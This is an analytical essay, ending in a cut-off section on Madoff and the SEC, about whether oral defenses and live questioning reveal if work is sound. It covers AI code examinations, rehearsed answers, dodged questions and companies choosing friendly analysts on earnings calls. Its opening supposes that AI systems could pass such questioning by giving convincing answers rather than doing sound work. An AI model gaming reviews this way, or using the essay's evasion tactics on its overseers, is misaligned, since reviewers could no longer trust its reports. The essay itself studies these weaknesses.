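# Rehearsed and Performative Defenses: Passing Questioning Without Sound Work

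## What does an oral defense test?

In an oral defense, an author answers live questions about a piece of work and then receives a verdict. Doctoral candidates go through one before they receive their degree, and British universities call it a viva voce, or viva. Engineering design reviews work in much the same way, as do auditors' interviews with a company's managers about its accounts. All of them rest on the assumption that people who can answer questions about their work have probably done it properly. Some authors pass without having done so, because they prepared their answers, steered the questions toward topics they could handle, or spoke confidently enough. AI systems could pass in the same way. They already write a lot of code and research, and may have to answer questions about it before anyone accepts it. Training that rewards a system for satisfying its questioner might teach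 it to do the work well, but it might only teach it to give convincing answers.

In the spring of 2026, a student in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel defended a submitted program by typing answers to three questions from an AI system in an unattended room. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) prints most of the exchange. The program contained a signal handler, a function that runs when the operating system interrupts a program with a signal, but the student had left it empty and done the printing elsewhere. The AI asked why the student had not printed inside the handler. The student replied that this would make it hard to keep track of waiting signals, and would be ugly and difficult to maintain. The AI gave the answer 3 out of 5. The student's points were reasonable but left out the main one, that the standard printing function is not safe to call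 from a signal handler.

The student then explained what one function reset between runs and why. That answer earned a 4, so the examination moved up to a hard question about how the program kept its output in the right order regardless of the order in which signals arrived. The student's answer earned a 5. A separate AI grader read the transcript, confirmed the three scores and gave the examination 91 out of 100, compared with a median of 88 for that exercise.

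The program here is the *artifact*, the work under examination. The student is the *author*, the person or AI system that presents the artifact and answers for it. The *examiner*, also a person or an AI system, asks the questions and gives the *verdict*. At Bar-Ilan, two AI agents shared that job and the verdict was a mark, though many defenses end in a pass or fail. The exchange was typed, but a typed defense still counts as "oral" if the examiner can follow up on the author's answers.

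The student's empty handler was the right design, but the student could not give the best reason for it. The mark of 3 was for the explanation, not the code.

### Right and wrong verdicts

Work is *sound* if its claims are true or if it does what it is supposed to do, regardless of how well anyone defends it. Examiners can pass or fail both sound and unsound work, so there are four combinations.

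| | Author passes | Author fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sound work | Correct pass | False fail |
| Unsound work | False pass | Correct fail |

A false pass can happen because the examiner doesn't ask about the faulty part. It can also come from *performance*, which is anything that improves the verdict without making the artifact sounder, such as fluency, confidence or prepared answers. Authors who expect questions have an incentive to practise these, and a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimize for it (Goodhart's law).

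Some people who know their work fail an oral defense because they cannot show that knowledge under pressure. Hurst (2026) argues that universities which mark fluency instead of understanding will penalise students who stammer (*In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn't competence*).

False fails are also easier to discover than false passes. Students at Bar-Ilan could appeal against any grade, and out of 461 graded cases, five appeals contested the oral examination. Staff upheld all five appeals. Students have no reason to appeal against a mark that is too high, so appeals rarely reveal false passes.

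### Authorship, understanding and soundness

If the author passes, the examiner might conclude that the author made the work, that the author understands it, or that the work is sound. One of these can be true without the others, although they often go together and it is easy to infer one from another.

Some defenses test only authorship. Church, Drake and Harris (2025), in *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education*, built a viva simulator on Google's Gemini model and instructed it to determine whether the student had written the submitted text. In their one published demonstration, Drake defended an undergraduate essay from 2012, which argued that the historical Jesus opposed the *prosbul*, a legal device for getting around the forgiveness of debts. After five questions, the model reported 95 out of 100 confidence that Drake had written the essay. Its written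 assessment also praised how successfully Drake had argued the case. A reader could easily take that praise to mean that the model had checked whether the historical thesis was right, which nobody had asked it to do.

The Bar-Ilan system rated authorship and understanding separately. The course allowed students to use AI assistants, so the grade depended on whether they could explain the code they submitted. Sarne and colleagues describe two cases from the staff reports. In the first, the code showed strong signs of machine generation, with the same pattern repeated across four files and no traces of development. The student still explained why a program can read its standard input only once, walked through a six-stage chain of commands, and scored 92. In the second, the student could not explain a `break` statement, the instruction that ends a loop. The student claimed that the loop kept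 running, which the submitted code contradicted, then asked for a different question, saying that someone else had written that line. This student scored 69, a passing mark at many universities, and the system referred the case to staff.

The system recorded authorship as established even for the student whose code looked machine-made. Its main evidence was how students talked about their code, especially whether they mentioned details that only someone who had worked on it would know. A student who had studied machine-written code closely enough could presumably talk that way too. It is hard to test authorship by questioning except by testing understanding, so the two are easy to confuse.

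Work may be sound even if no human understands it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The proof came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet, and he quoted a specialist who found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Any human questioned as the author that week would have done badly.

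The opposite case, in which an author understands flawed work and defends it well, matters more for anyone relying on a defense as a check. If the Bar-Ilan examiner noticed a flaw in a program, it could drop its planned topic and ask the student to explain the flaw. It gave its top score to answers that explained what the code did and why, so a student who described exactly how the bug arose would have shown excellent understanding of a program that did not work. That student would at least know about the problem. A researcher might know every step of an analysis but be unaware that the spreadsheet behind it had lost a column. That researcher could pass by answering questions about method honestly, without any performance, even though the results were wrong.

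### Oral scores and code quality in one course

Do people who defend their work better have better work? *Explain Your Code* gives some of the most direct evidence, because the design kept judgments of the program apart from judgments of the defense. The system examined 247 students over three exercises, in 546 sittings of 16 minutes each. It consisted of three AI agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6:

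- The examiner read the student's code and asked three questions tied to specific lines, making them harder or easier according to the answers.
- The code reviewer read the assignment and the code, and gave a quality score for how much of the specification the program covered and how correctly. It never saw the examination.
- The grader read the transcript and gave the oral score. It had no direct access to the code, though it saw the lines the examiner had quoted and the marks the examiner had given each answer.

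The final grade was three quarters oral score and one quarter code quality. Sarne and colleagues kept the inputs to the two scores separate so that clean code could not inflate the oral score and a fluent defense could not inflate the code score.

The researchers chose the third exercise in advance as their main test because the whole class had to take the AI examination on it. On that exercise, the oral score was uncorrelated with the quality score of the same program. The Spearman correlation, which compares how two measures rank the same people and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.073 (95% interval −0.205 to 0.063). The oral score did correlate with students' grade averages across their degrees, at 0.419 (interval 0.294 to 0.523). Results were similar for the other exercises.

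| Spearman correlation | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 | Exercise 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral score and code quality | −0.014 | −0.106 | −0.073 |
| Oral score and grade average | 0.330 | 0.392 | 0.419 |
| Code quality and grade average | 0.068 | −0.004 | 0.045 |

This was a success for Sarne and colleagues, who wanted to measure the student's understanding and had predicted that the score would not simply reflect how good the code was. The same figures are a reason for caution about using a defense to judge whether the code is good.

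It is unclear how strong this warning is, because several things could push the correlation toward zero. The most important is that the programs differed little in quality, and correlations shrink when one measure barely varies. On the third exercise, the code quality scores had a standard deviation of 7.5 points, against 8.8 for the oral scores, and the middle half of the code quality scores lay within 7 points of one another. The gap was wider on the other two exercises, where the standard deviations were 6.9 and 4.9 for code quality and about 12.6 for the oral scores. Nearly all the programs also worked. On the first two exercises, the course also ran automatic tests, and about 99% of the students who took the oral examination had scored 90 or above on them. The study therefore mostly compares good programs with slightly better ones, and it includes too few students defending badly broken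 programs to show how often they would pass the questioning.

An AI reviewer judged soundness by reading the code, and its judgments could be badly wrong. On the third exercise, it wrongly took points off 148 of 216 submissions for a fault in a file that the course staff had supplied. Correcting those scores moves the correlation from −0.073 to 0.002 and lowers the standard deviation of code quality to 6.9, so the error did not produce the result.

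Neither score was very consistent between exercises. A student's two oral scores correlated at 0.313, and the two code quality scores at 0.388, or 0.277 after the correction. Such noise obscures any relation between the two measures. If these figures are treated as the reliability of each score, even a perfect underlying relation would appear as a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.35, the square root of their product. The figures surely understate reliability, because the sittings concerned different programs and a student may have understood one better than the other. Still, a result near zero could hide a modest link between explaining code well and writing good code. Human examiners were about as inconsistent in one comparison, a course of 628 students cited by Sarne and colleagues, in which two short oral examinations by staff correlated at 0.34.

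The link with grade averages also needs some caution. No human examiner scored the same students, so nobody knows whether a person would have given similar marks. Students who typed more got higher oral scores, and their longer answers may have been better or may only have looked better. On the third exercise, controlling for length lowers the correlation between oral scores and grade averages from 0.415 to 0.349, so most of it remains. Part of the remainder could come from the grader rewarding some other feature of good students' writing.

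The figures suggest that when most of the programs work, a student's ability to explain their program is weak evidence that it is better than a classmate's.

### A voice examination at New York University

Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, began with the opposite problem. Students in a course on managing AI products handed in clear, well-argued project analyses, but when the teachers asked in class about the choices behind them, many students could not explain even one. Ipeirotis and Rizakos report this as an impression and give no count. Sarne and colleagues cite a similar finding from before generative AI, that about a third of beginners whose programs passed the automatic tests struggled to explain their code. AI has probably widened this existing gap between the work students submit and what they can explain.

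They responded with a final exam conducted by a voice agent, which 36 students took in December 2025 and 37 in March 2026. The agent asked about the student's project and then about a business case from the course. Three language models from different companies scored the transcript independently, then read one another's reasoning and revised their scores. After revising, the three models agreed exactly on 74% of the individual marks in the first cohort, up from 29%, and on 86% in the second, up from 49%.

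Agreement among graders is reliability. Ipeirotis and Rizakos say they have not shown that the grades are valid, that is, that they match students' real competence. Their only check against human judgment was informal. The instructor and a teaching assistant also graded the first cohort. The instructor graded more generously than two of the three models, but gave way on most of the differences after reading the evidence those models had quoted. In each cohort, about two thirds of survey respondents felt that the exam had tested their actual understanding.

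The exam could measure very little about the quality of the projects. The agent received summaries and never saw the submitted work, so it could not point to an accuracy figure on a slide and ask how the student had validated it. Ipeirotis and Rizakos list that kind of question as a future improvement. Graders also marked communication as one of five criteria, each worth four points out of twenty. This is sensible in a course for future product managers, but it means part of the grade rewarded delivery by design. Having to speak put some students at a disadvantage, and one international student said the difficulty was articulating thoughts under pressure in English, not the material.

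In the first cohort, the agent was supposed to pick one of eight cases at random, but for most of a week it picked the same one in 6 of 7 examinations, so students could have warned each other which case to expect. For the second cohort, the case was chosen by a random number generated in code, and all eight came up.

### The return of oral defenses in 2026

Universities had long known that questioning students about their work was informative, but they rarely did it because it took too many hours. AI changed that by making written work easy to produce and much weaker evidence of what its author knew. In September 2026, ResponseSource's *AI weakens written assessments, driving a return to live exams* reported on interviews with ten European business school deans, conducted for the Graduate Management Admission Council. Nova School of Business and Economics in Portugal had lengthened its thesis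 defenses, and Frankfurt School was bringing back oral examinations. Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026) reported the same shift.

Nova's dean, Pedro Oliveira, said that if AI had written a thesis, "it will be obvious in 30 seconds." The Bar-Ilan student who scored 92 on code that looked machine-made is a reason to doubt this. Even if Oliveira is right, detecting AI authorship doesn't show whether the thesis is correct. Peter Todd, the dean of Imperial College Business School, called the move to live assessment the "performative arts", and critics fear something close to that. In England, where the university regulator wants assessment that can withstand AI, Wright and Ji (2026) warn in *AI has universities talking about oral assessment* that universities may end up rewarding smooth talking.

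Researchers have begun to ask the same of one another. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting to include a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* justifies the requirement by saying that AI tools let people make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field, and that such authors would probably be unable to answer basic questions at the conference. The committee also feared a large increase in submissions. The two previous meetings drew about 800 each, and STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665.

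A video is a weaker test than a defense because nobody asks the authors questions. They choose what to cover and can record it again until it goes well. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let them use AI to prepare the slides and organize the talk, although a human author must give it and appear on screen. Reviewers do not have to watch the video. They judge mainly the paper, and authors are not allowed to use the video to correct an error in it or supply a missing proof.

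Yet the same instructions allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. STOC has therefore chosen to tolerate some false fails, as defined in the table above. This is defensible because a conference also exists so that people can learn from the speakers, and a session is useless if nobody can explain the theorem, even if it is correct. The committee calls the new rules experiments.

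Hiring committees care more about the author than about any single paper. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) relays a statement by a group of theory faculty who want committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward and to test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them. One method they suggest is a "chalk talk", in which the candidate explains the work at a blackboard. Fortnow also points out that papers in the field list their authors alphabetically, so committees already struggled to tell who had done what, and that candidates will word their disclosures of AI use carefully once those start to affect hiring.

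## What can prepared answers hide?

Nearly all advice for oral defenses includes preparing answers. A *stock answer* is one that an author composes beforehand for a question they expect. It may clearly describe careful work or give a plausible reason for something the author did badly, and the two may sound much the same to an examiner.

### How authors prepare

Candidates start by collecting likely questions. *Preparing for your Viva*, a guide from SGSSS, a Scottish graduate school for social scientists, lists five that would suit almost any thesis: what is original about the research, why the candidate chose the methodology, how the work contributes to the field, what its strengths and weaknesses are, and what the candidate would do differently. The guide also tells candidates to read their examiners' work to anticipate other questions. *Living the Viva* (McNeill, Benitez-Capistros and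 colleagues, 2024) suggests attending other people's defenses and noting what the jury asks.

Candidates then write the questions down and compose answers while rereading the thesis. McNeill and colleagues provide a table of model answers, with gaps for the details. The general rule is to justify places and dates on scientific rather than practical grounds. A candidate who did interviews in Brazil, for example, should explain the criteria for choosing the country, not answer "I selected Brazil because I speak Portuguese." Someone planning to take water samples in July and August should talk about the dry season, not the semester break.

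Often both reasons are true. But if the holidays settled the dates, the recommended answer replaces the actual reason with one the candidate thought of later, and the examiner can't easily tell.

Candidates usually have help preparing their answers. *How to succeed at medical interviews*, a guide for doctors applying for jobs, recommends writing answers down because written answers are easier to refine and get feedback on. McNeill and colleagues interviewed three new doctors whose supervisors had helped them craft answers and rebuttals to possible challenges. Such answers are partly the supervisor's work, so an examiner may credit the candidate with the supervisor's understanding.

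The last step is a mock defense, in which supervisors or fellow students play the examiners. In the University of Essex's *Mock tales* (2024), a doctoral researcher advises holding it early enough to revise the answers that went badly. McNeill and colleagues want candidates to practice until their responses are "reflexes", and the University of Utah's *Oral Examinations* suggests that medical students approach the examination as an actor approaches a part. For *Neurosurgery Trainees’ Perspectives of the ‘Mock Viva’* (2018), McKenna, Masters and colleagues interviewed six trainees. The three who had taken the real examination all stressed that mocks had helped them develop a system for answering.

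Whether a mock defense can improve the thesis depends on its timing. SGSSS recommends one before submission, when the candidate still has time to fix any gaps it reveals. It also recommends one after submission, when the candidate can improve only the answers.

There is little good evidence on how much practice raises the chance of passing. *Enhancing Resident Engagement and Oral Board Preparation Through a Flipped Classroom Model* (Duncan, Velez and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing part of a weekly lecture for trainee surgeons with practice oral questions. First-time passes in the oral board examination rose from 6 of 11 graduates before the change to 8 of 10 afterwards, but with so few people, that could easily be chance. First-time passes in the written examination went from 11 of 11 to 9 of 10, so there is no sign that the later group simply knew more surgery. In *Simulation Curriculum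 Improves Emergency Medicine Resident Preparedness*, the share of trainees who thought they would probably pass rose from 23.8% to 81.0% after a simulated examination, but this measures only their confidence.

### Where a stock answer runs out

In an invented example, a doctoral candidate measured nitrate pollution in a river during July and August because there were no classes to teach. The examiner asks why the candidate chose those months. The candidate has practiced a good answer, and replies that they are the dry season, so rain did not disturb the readings, and that a future study should cover the wet season too.

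The examiner then asks what rain would have done to the readings. The candidate had expected that question as well, and explains that rain washes fertilizer off the fields, so nitrate levels would probably have been higher. The examiner turns to a table in the fourth chapter, where the thesis concludes that the river's annual average is within the legal limit, and asks how the candidate calculated an annual average from two dry months. The candidate had averaged the July and August readings and labeled the result annual. According to the candidate's previous answer, that figure is probably too low.

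The first question was predictable from the thesis, and the second from the first answer. The third depended on the second answer and on one particular table. Possible questions multiply quickly. If there are five likely opening questions and each answer invites five plausible follow-ups, a candidate who wants a stock answer for everything needs 5 for the opening questions, 25 for the first round of follow-ups and 125 for the second round. A candidate who calculated the average properly can just describe the calculation, without memorizing any of these answers.

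But a candidate who already knows about the problem can prepare for that one line of questioning and ignore the rest. SGSSS's advice to identify weak spots and formulate responses to them also helps with this. Stock answers therefore probably hide flaws the author knows about better than flaws the author has missed.

The examiner also has to notice the table and ask the third question. McNeill and colleagues warn candidates that jury members are busy and often do not read every word of a thesis.

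Mock examiners also miss things. Times Higher Education's *Push for viva ground rules* reports on a survey of 29 British postgraduates. Of these, 90% found their mock vivas helpful, but a common complaint was that the mock had left out important questions that came up in the real viva. The survey does not show whether candidates answered these unrehearsed questions any worse.

### Scripted answers on earnings calls

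Examiners rarely learn what a candidate's stock answers hid, because few people check a thesis again after it has passed. Companies are easier to study because their later results become public. Every quarter, managers of many listed companies hold an earnings call, where they present results and take questions from analysts and investors. The accounts are like the thesis, the managers are like the candidate defending it, and the listeners are like examiners who give their verdict by buying or selling shares.

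Lee (2016), in *Can Investors Detect Managers' Lack of Spontaneity?*, examined 40,820 of these calls at 2,863 firms. Lee inferred whether managers had scripted their answers by comparing the style of the answers with the style of the opening remarks, which managers usually read from a text. If the two styles are very similar, the managers probably scripted their answers too. Style is a better guide than subject matter because a manager asked about a factory closure will talk about the factory whether or not the answer was scripted.

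When managers' answers sounded more scripted, the company's shares tended to do worse on the day of the call and over the next 90 days, and its later earnings tended to be worse too. The earnings matter most because they don't depend on what listeners thought of the call. Some of the managers who stuck to a script presumably knew or suspected that trouble was coming.

The share price fell in two stages, which gives some idea of how much the listeners noticed. If they had understood immediately what the scripted answers implied, the whole drop should have come on the day of the call, with no predictable fall afterwards, whereas if they had noticed nothing, there should have been no drop that day. In an invented example, a share loses 0.5% on the day of the call, compared with similar shares, and another 1.5% over the next 90 days, so investors recognized about a quarter of the problem immediately.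 Lee's results fit this general pattern, in which listeners noticed something but reacted too little.

Those 90 days will usually include the next quarterly results, so part of the later fall may have come when the company published the bad news. The fall on the day of the call is harder to interpret, because investors may have sold over vague answers without realizing they were scripted. A few alert investors can also move a price while everyone else on the call notices nothing.

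In a press release from the American Accounting Association, which published the study, Lee advises investors to listen for shifts between spontaneous and scripted answers within a call, because a shift may indicate a sensitive subject. This seems sensible, since some managers always sound stiff and comparing a manager's answers with one another allows for that. An average across 40,820 calls is also a weak basis for judging any single company.

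### How common scripting is

Lee assumed that answers were more likely than opening remarks to be spontaneous. For *Creating Firm Disclosures*, Amel-Zadeh, Scherf and Soltes (2019) sent 500 listed American firms a questionnaire in 2017 about how they prepared for calls, and 193 replied. Of the firms that replied, 92% prepared responses to possible questions, 59% scripted most of the question session, and another 7% scripted all of it. Chief executives spent an average of 9 hours preparing for a call, and chief financial officers spent 16.

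The process is close to what doctoral candidates do. Amel-Zadeh and colleagues quote T-Mobile's head of investor relations, who described three or four preparation sessions followed by one or two rehearsals in which staff put the toughest likely questions to top management. Before the call, 36% of the firms discussed topics with analysts and investors. Others have to guess the questions. In the survey behind IR Impact's *Management input and audience interaction*, more than eight in ten investor relations staff said they followed analysts' research for this purpose, and just over six in ten followed the calls of similar companies. In another survey, reported by IR Magazine, 25% of companies did not rehearse the call and 24% scripted no answers.

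If two thirds of companies script most or all of their answers, a script alone is a poor warning sign. Lee's measure may partly reflect how well managers deliver their scripts. A manager who has rehearsed enough to sound natural could count as spontaneous, so the measure could miss some of the managers who deliver scripts best.

It could also mistake unscripted answers for scripted ones, because a manager who writes their own opening remarks might sound the same throughout the call. At the firms Amel-Zadeh and colleagues surveyed, investor relations staff did the most work on the opening remarks, followed by chief financial officers and then chief executives, so this probably happens at some companies.

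### Do honest authors prepare just as much?

Honest people prepare for questioning too, and examining bodies encourage it. The American Board of Orthopaedic Surgery, which certifies surgeons, highly recommends that candidates watch the film of a mock oral examination in its *Videos to Help Prepare for Part II Application and Examination*. In part of the real examination, candidates defend their own work. According to the board's *Case Lists* page, they must list every operation they performed as the primary surgeon over six months, and the board picks 12 cases for them to present. Rereading their notes and practicing their explanations would not be a good reason to suspect these surgeons of hiding complications.

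Preparation can also keep candidates who know their subject from failing. McKenna and colleagues give the pass rate for the British neurosurgery examination as 50–60%, and some of the trainees in their study described people who knew the material well but presented it badly. Candidates under pressure may also agree that correct work is wrong. McNeill and colleagues give the example of an examiner who insists that the capital of Burundi is Bujumbura, although it moved to Gitega in 2018. A nervous candidate whose thesis correctly says Gitega might apologize and promise to change it, which would introduce an error.

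The same guide tells candidates to admit real mistakes at once and work out which other parts of the thesis those mistakes affect. It also warns them not to bring up irrelevant material just because they prepared it. A candidate who follows that advice could be well rehearsed and still help the examiner find problems.

Lee found that scripted answers predicted worse earnings. That would not happen if preparation were equally common and equally innocent at every company. Scripting, or at least sounding scripted, is therefore more common at companies whose later earnings are worse.

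That still doesn't prove concealment. A company in difficulty expects hostile questions and possibly lawsuits, so its lawyers may insist on checking every sentence. Its managers could disclose everything they should and still sound scripted. The company's difficulties would then explain both the script and the later earnings, and the script would have hidden nothing. In the press release, Lee concedes that scripting may be the lesser evil for managers when they risk accidentally disclosing something unfavorable. That is consistent with both possibilities, since a manager might want to avoid such a disclosure because the information is damaging, or because it is uncertain and easy to misunderstand.

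The delayed fall in share prices is some evidence of concealment, because investors who had heard all the bad news on the call should have reacted to it then. But investors can be slow to react even to bad news that a company announces openly.

Some of the findings by Amel-Zadeh and colleagues favor the innocent explanation. At 65% of the firms, preparation for the call began before managers had even preliminary results for the quarter, on average about two weeks before. Much of this early work must be routine, although managers may already have had a fair idea of how the quarter was going. The researchers also tested whether preparation was related to the use of words associated with deception or anxiety, and reported no clear result.

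The researchers also found that managers who improvised more took about 10% more questions, so scripted calls gave analysts fewer chances to find a problem. The findings on tone are harder to use because the researchers associate more negative and less positive language with improvised answers in the introduction but with prepared answers in the results section.

Measuring how much an answer reveals is probably more useful than treating every script as a cover-up. *Executives vs. Chatbots* measures this by giving chatbots the same questions that executives answered on earnings calls. The more an executive's answer differs from the chatbots' answers, the more new information it presumably contains. This difference strongly predicted the liquidity of a company's shares, meaning how easily investors can trade them without moving the price.

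An examiner could apply the same comparison to a thesis. A chatbot given only the abstract of the river study could probably explain why someone might sample in the dry season, so the candidate's first answer was weak evidence of careful work, even if it sounded spontaneous. But the chatbot would have had no information about how the candidate calculated the annual average.

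## How do authors steer questioning toward their strengths?

The candidate in the river example has no good explanation for the annual average, but could still pass by keeping the examiner's attention off it. *Steering* means influencing which questions an examiner asks, who the examiner is, or which question the author answers. When the examiner asks about the average, the candidate could talk at length about why dry-season readings are reliable. A supervisor could suggest an examiner who admires the project and rarely checks tables. The candidate could open with a long presentation on sampling and leave the table out of the slides.

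Psychologists have tested how often listeners notice a dodged question, and financial economists have measured what happens after companies pick friendly questioners. Control over the material and the agenda is harder to measure, but official investigations of Bernard Madoff's investment fraud and of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia describe it in detail.

### Answering a different question

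Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense during much of the Vietnam War, said he had learned to answer the question he wished someone had asked. *The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011) found that listeners can fail to notice when a speaker answers a similar question instead of the one asked.

In the first of four experiments, Rogers and Norton showed 333 people a four-minute video of a mock political debate. The second speaker always gave the same answer about universal health care, but some viewers heard a question about health care and others heard one about illegal drug use. Viewers then picked the question's topic from a list of four. Of those who heard the health care question, 85% chose correctly. When the speaker dodged the drug question, only 45% chose correctly, and another 40% thought the question had been about health care. The answer was clear enough that 94% of a separate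 group who read it matched it to health care.

The other three experiments used the same answer and varied the conditions. The percentages are the listeners who correctly recalled the question.

| Experiment | Listeners | Speaker answered the question | Speaker answered a similar question | Added condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 85% | 45% | 69% after a dodge, among viewers told to watch for one |
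| 2 | 243 | 82% | 54% | 70% when the answer was far off the topic |
| 3 | 275 | 84% | 67% | 84% when the speaker answered the right question haltingly |
| 4 | 288 | 85% | 39% | 88% after a dodge, with the question kept on screen |

The 45% in the first experiment is an average over three sets of instructions. Among viewers who saw the dodge, 25% recalled the question if they had been thinking about whether they liked the speakers, which is no better than guessing. The figure was 39% for those with no instructions and 69% for those told to check whether the speakers answered their questions. Rogers and Norton think people have limited attention and by default use it to judge the speaker as a person. An examiner's job is to judge answers, so the 69% is probably the most relevant figure, but almost a third of that group still got the question wrong.

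A dodge can fail when the answer is too far from the question's topic. In the second experiment, most listeners who heard the health care answer after a question about the War on Terror remembered the question. They also rated the speaker lower, giving an average of 2.75 on a scale from 1 to 6 that combined trust, liking, honesty and ability. The average was 3.28 after the question about drugs and 3.46 after the question about health care, and the difference between those last two averages could be due to chance.

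The third experiment compared a fluent dodge with a clumsy honest attempt. The clumsy speaker answered the health care question in the usual words, but with pauses and many "um"s. Viewers rated this speaker 2.78, compared with 3.24 for one who fluently answered a question about drugs by talking about health care, and 3.31 for one who fluently gave the right answer. An author without a smooth answer ready may therefore make a better impression by changing the subject slightly than by trying to answer.

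Some listeners in Rogers and Norton's experiments apparently knew what the question was but either didn't compare it with the answer or didn't mind the mismatch. Rogers and Norton treat remembering the question as the sign that a listener has detected the dodge. But in their second experiment, listeners who remembered the question rated the speaker about the same as listeners who had forgotten it. In the third, two thirds of viewers remembered the question about drugs, yet the dodge hardly hurt the speaker's rating.

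The fourth experiment tested keeping the question on screen while the speaker answers, a simple remedy that television networks sometimes use. Recall of the question after a dodge rose from 39% to 88%. This is a large effect, though an expected one, since viewers had longer to read the question. Rogers and Norton report no ratings from this experiment, so it doesn't show that viewers held the dodge against the speaker. They also warn that networks often display a vague label such as "the economy", which could make dodging easier. An examiner who writes down "annual average" would have the same problem, because a speech about dry-season readings could seem to cover it. A full question, such as "How did you get a yearly figure from two months?", is harder to dodge.

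All these listeners were onlookers. Examiners should do better because they choose their own questions and can repeat them, but these experiments didn't test that. Rogers and Norton think questioners could do better or worse than onlookers, since they have more reason to want the truth but also have to keep up a conversation. Panel members listening to a colleague's questions are closer to the people in the experiments.

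### Choosing who asks

Companies often choose who speaks on their earnings calls, which can spare them from having to dodge awkward questions. Cohen, Lou and Malloy (2013) studied American calls from 2003 to 2011 in *Playing Favorites*. A later version of the paper, *Casting Conference Calls*, extended the data to early 2015 and added four other countries.

The later version describes how companies choose who asks questions on calls run by InterCall, a firm that handled over 85% of the quarterly calls of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies. Callers must sign in, and many companies use software that lists participants and their employers and shows who wants to ask a question. The company's team, which typically includes the chief executive, the finance chief and a lawyer, uses a private line to tell the operator whom to call on, in what order and when to stop.

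In the 2013 draft, an average of 11.45 analysts covered each company, and 4.26 of them asked a question on a typical call. Cohen and colleagues scored the analysts' published recommendations from 1 (strong sell) to 5 (strong buy). Analysts who asked questions averaged 3.73, and the others averaged 3.53. The researchers say a company "casts" its call if the analysts who speak are more favorable than those who don't.

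One example is Sealed Air, the maker of Bubble Wrap. Eleven analysts covered the company in April 2007, but those who spoke on its call rated its stock particularly highly. They joked with the chief executive and asked little about the coming quarter. One had published her concerns before the call, and the chief executive thanked her for this and said he was prepared for the question. Three months later, Sealed Air missed its forecasts and reported its first negative free cash flow after 20 positive quarters, and its shares fell 7%.

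The pattern held across the sample. Cohen and colleagues measured casting by the gap between the average recommendations of the analysts who spoke and those who did not. In the 2013 draft, a gap one standard deviation larger predicted 14% more restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. It also predicted worse earnings relative to forecasts in the next quarter. The share price reaction to those earnings was 35% lower than the average of 0.46%. This difference of about 0.16 percentage points is far too small to identify which companies are hiding something.

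In the paper's later version, an investor who bought shares in companies that had not cast their previous call, and bet against those that had, would have earned 1.29 to 1.49 percentage points a month more than standard risk models predict. The draft's estimates were 0.91 to 1.01 points. Share prices did not recover over the following months, so investors had probably learned something lasting about these companies.

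Casting seems to have worked in the short run. Share prices reacted better to earnings on cast calls than to comparable earnings on other calls. Prices fell later, mainly when a company stopped casting.

Cohen and colleagues could not see who had been refused. They asked InterCall and the companies for lists of analysts who had wanted to speak, but neither provided them. The researchers therefore could not rule out that skeptical analysts just ask fewer questions. To check this, they looked for calls that ended with an announcement that there were no more questions, since the company had presumably let everyone speak. They found no significant fall in share prices after those calls, but prices did fall after cast calls without such an announcement.

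That result fits deliberate selection, but companies with nothing to hide may also be more willing to take questions until the queue is empty. The timing is better evidence of selection. The gap in recommendations was 40% larger at companies that issued new shares that quarter or the next, and 23% larger at those that had met forecasts exactly or beaten them by one cent. A company about to sell shares benefits from a high share price, and one that has barely met its forecast may not want anyone to ask how it did so. Skeptical analysts have no obvious reason to ask fewer questions at those times.

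A company can get gentler questions without excluding every critic. Analysts who ask a question on a call are more accurate in their next earnings forecasts, so a turn to speak is worth having. Those who ask positive questions are more likely to get another turn on a later call, and those who ask negative ones are less likely to, so analysts who understand this have a reason to be polite. The later version estimates that 17–22% of companies cast their calls in a given quarter, but that figure assumes that an unusually large gap in recommendations is deliberate.

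Companies that persisted in casting lost analysts, about 0.14 for each additional quarter of casting in a year, and episodes most often lasted a single quarter. A doctoral candidate usually faces one examination, so a supervisor who finds a sympathetic examiner has less reason to worry about later consequences.

### How Madoff kept examiners from the decisive records

Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying some clients with other clients' money while pretending to earn it by trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, received six substantive complaints about him between 1992 and December 2008, when he confessed. It conducted two investigations and three examinations related to his investment business but never established whether the trades existed.

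The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, spent more than eight months finding out why. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), Kotz told the Senate that the essential step in such a case is to verify the trading through an independent third party. The obvious one was the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps central records of who holds which securities. SEC staff came close several times:

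| What staff asked for | What they received | What they left unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| DTC records, in 1992 | Records supplied by Madoff himself | They did not ask the DTC |
| An explanation of his options trading | Madoff's statement that he no longer used options | The answer conflicted with the strategy he claimed to follow |
| Trading records from the institution that supposedly cleared his trades, in the 2005 examination | A reply that the account had no activity | An assistant director did not follow up, and examiners testified that they never saw the reply |
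| His options positions on a certain date, from a self-regulatory body for brokers, in an investigation opened in 2006 | A report that there were none | They took no further steps |

The exchange about options comes from a summary by the law firm Cooley, *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled*. Options are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price, and they mattered because Madoff claimed to trade an implausible volume of them. In 2004 the SEC had found e-mails in which another firm explained step by step that no exchange handled enough options for his strategy and that he could hardly have found anyone to trade them with privately. Madoff avoided the problem by saying he had stopped using options, without explaining any of the earlier trades.

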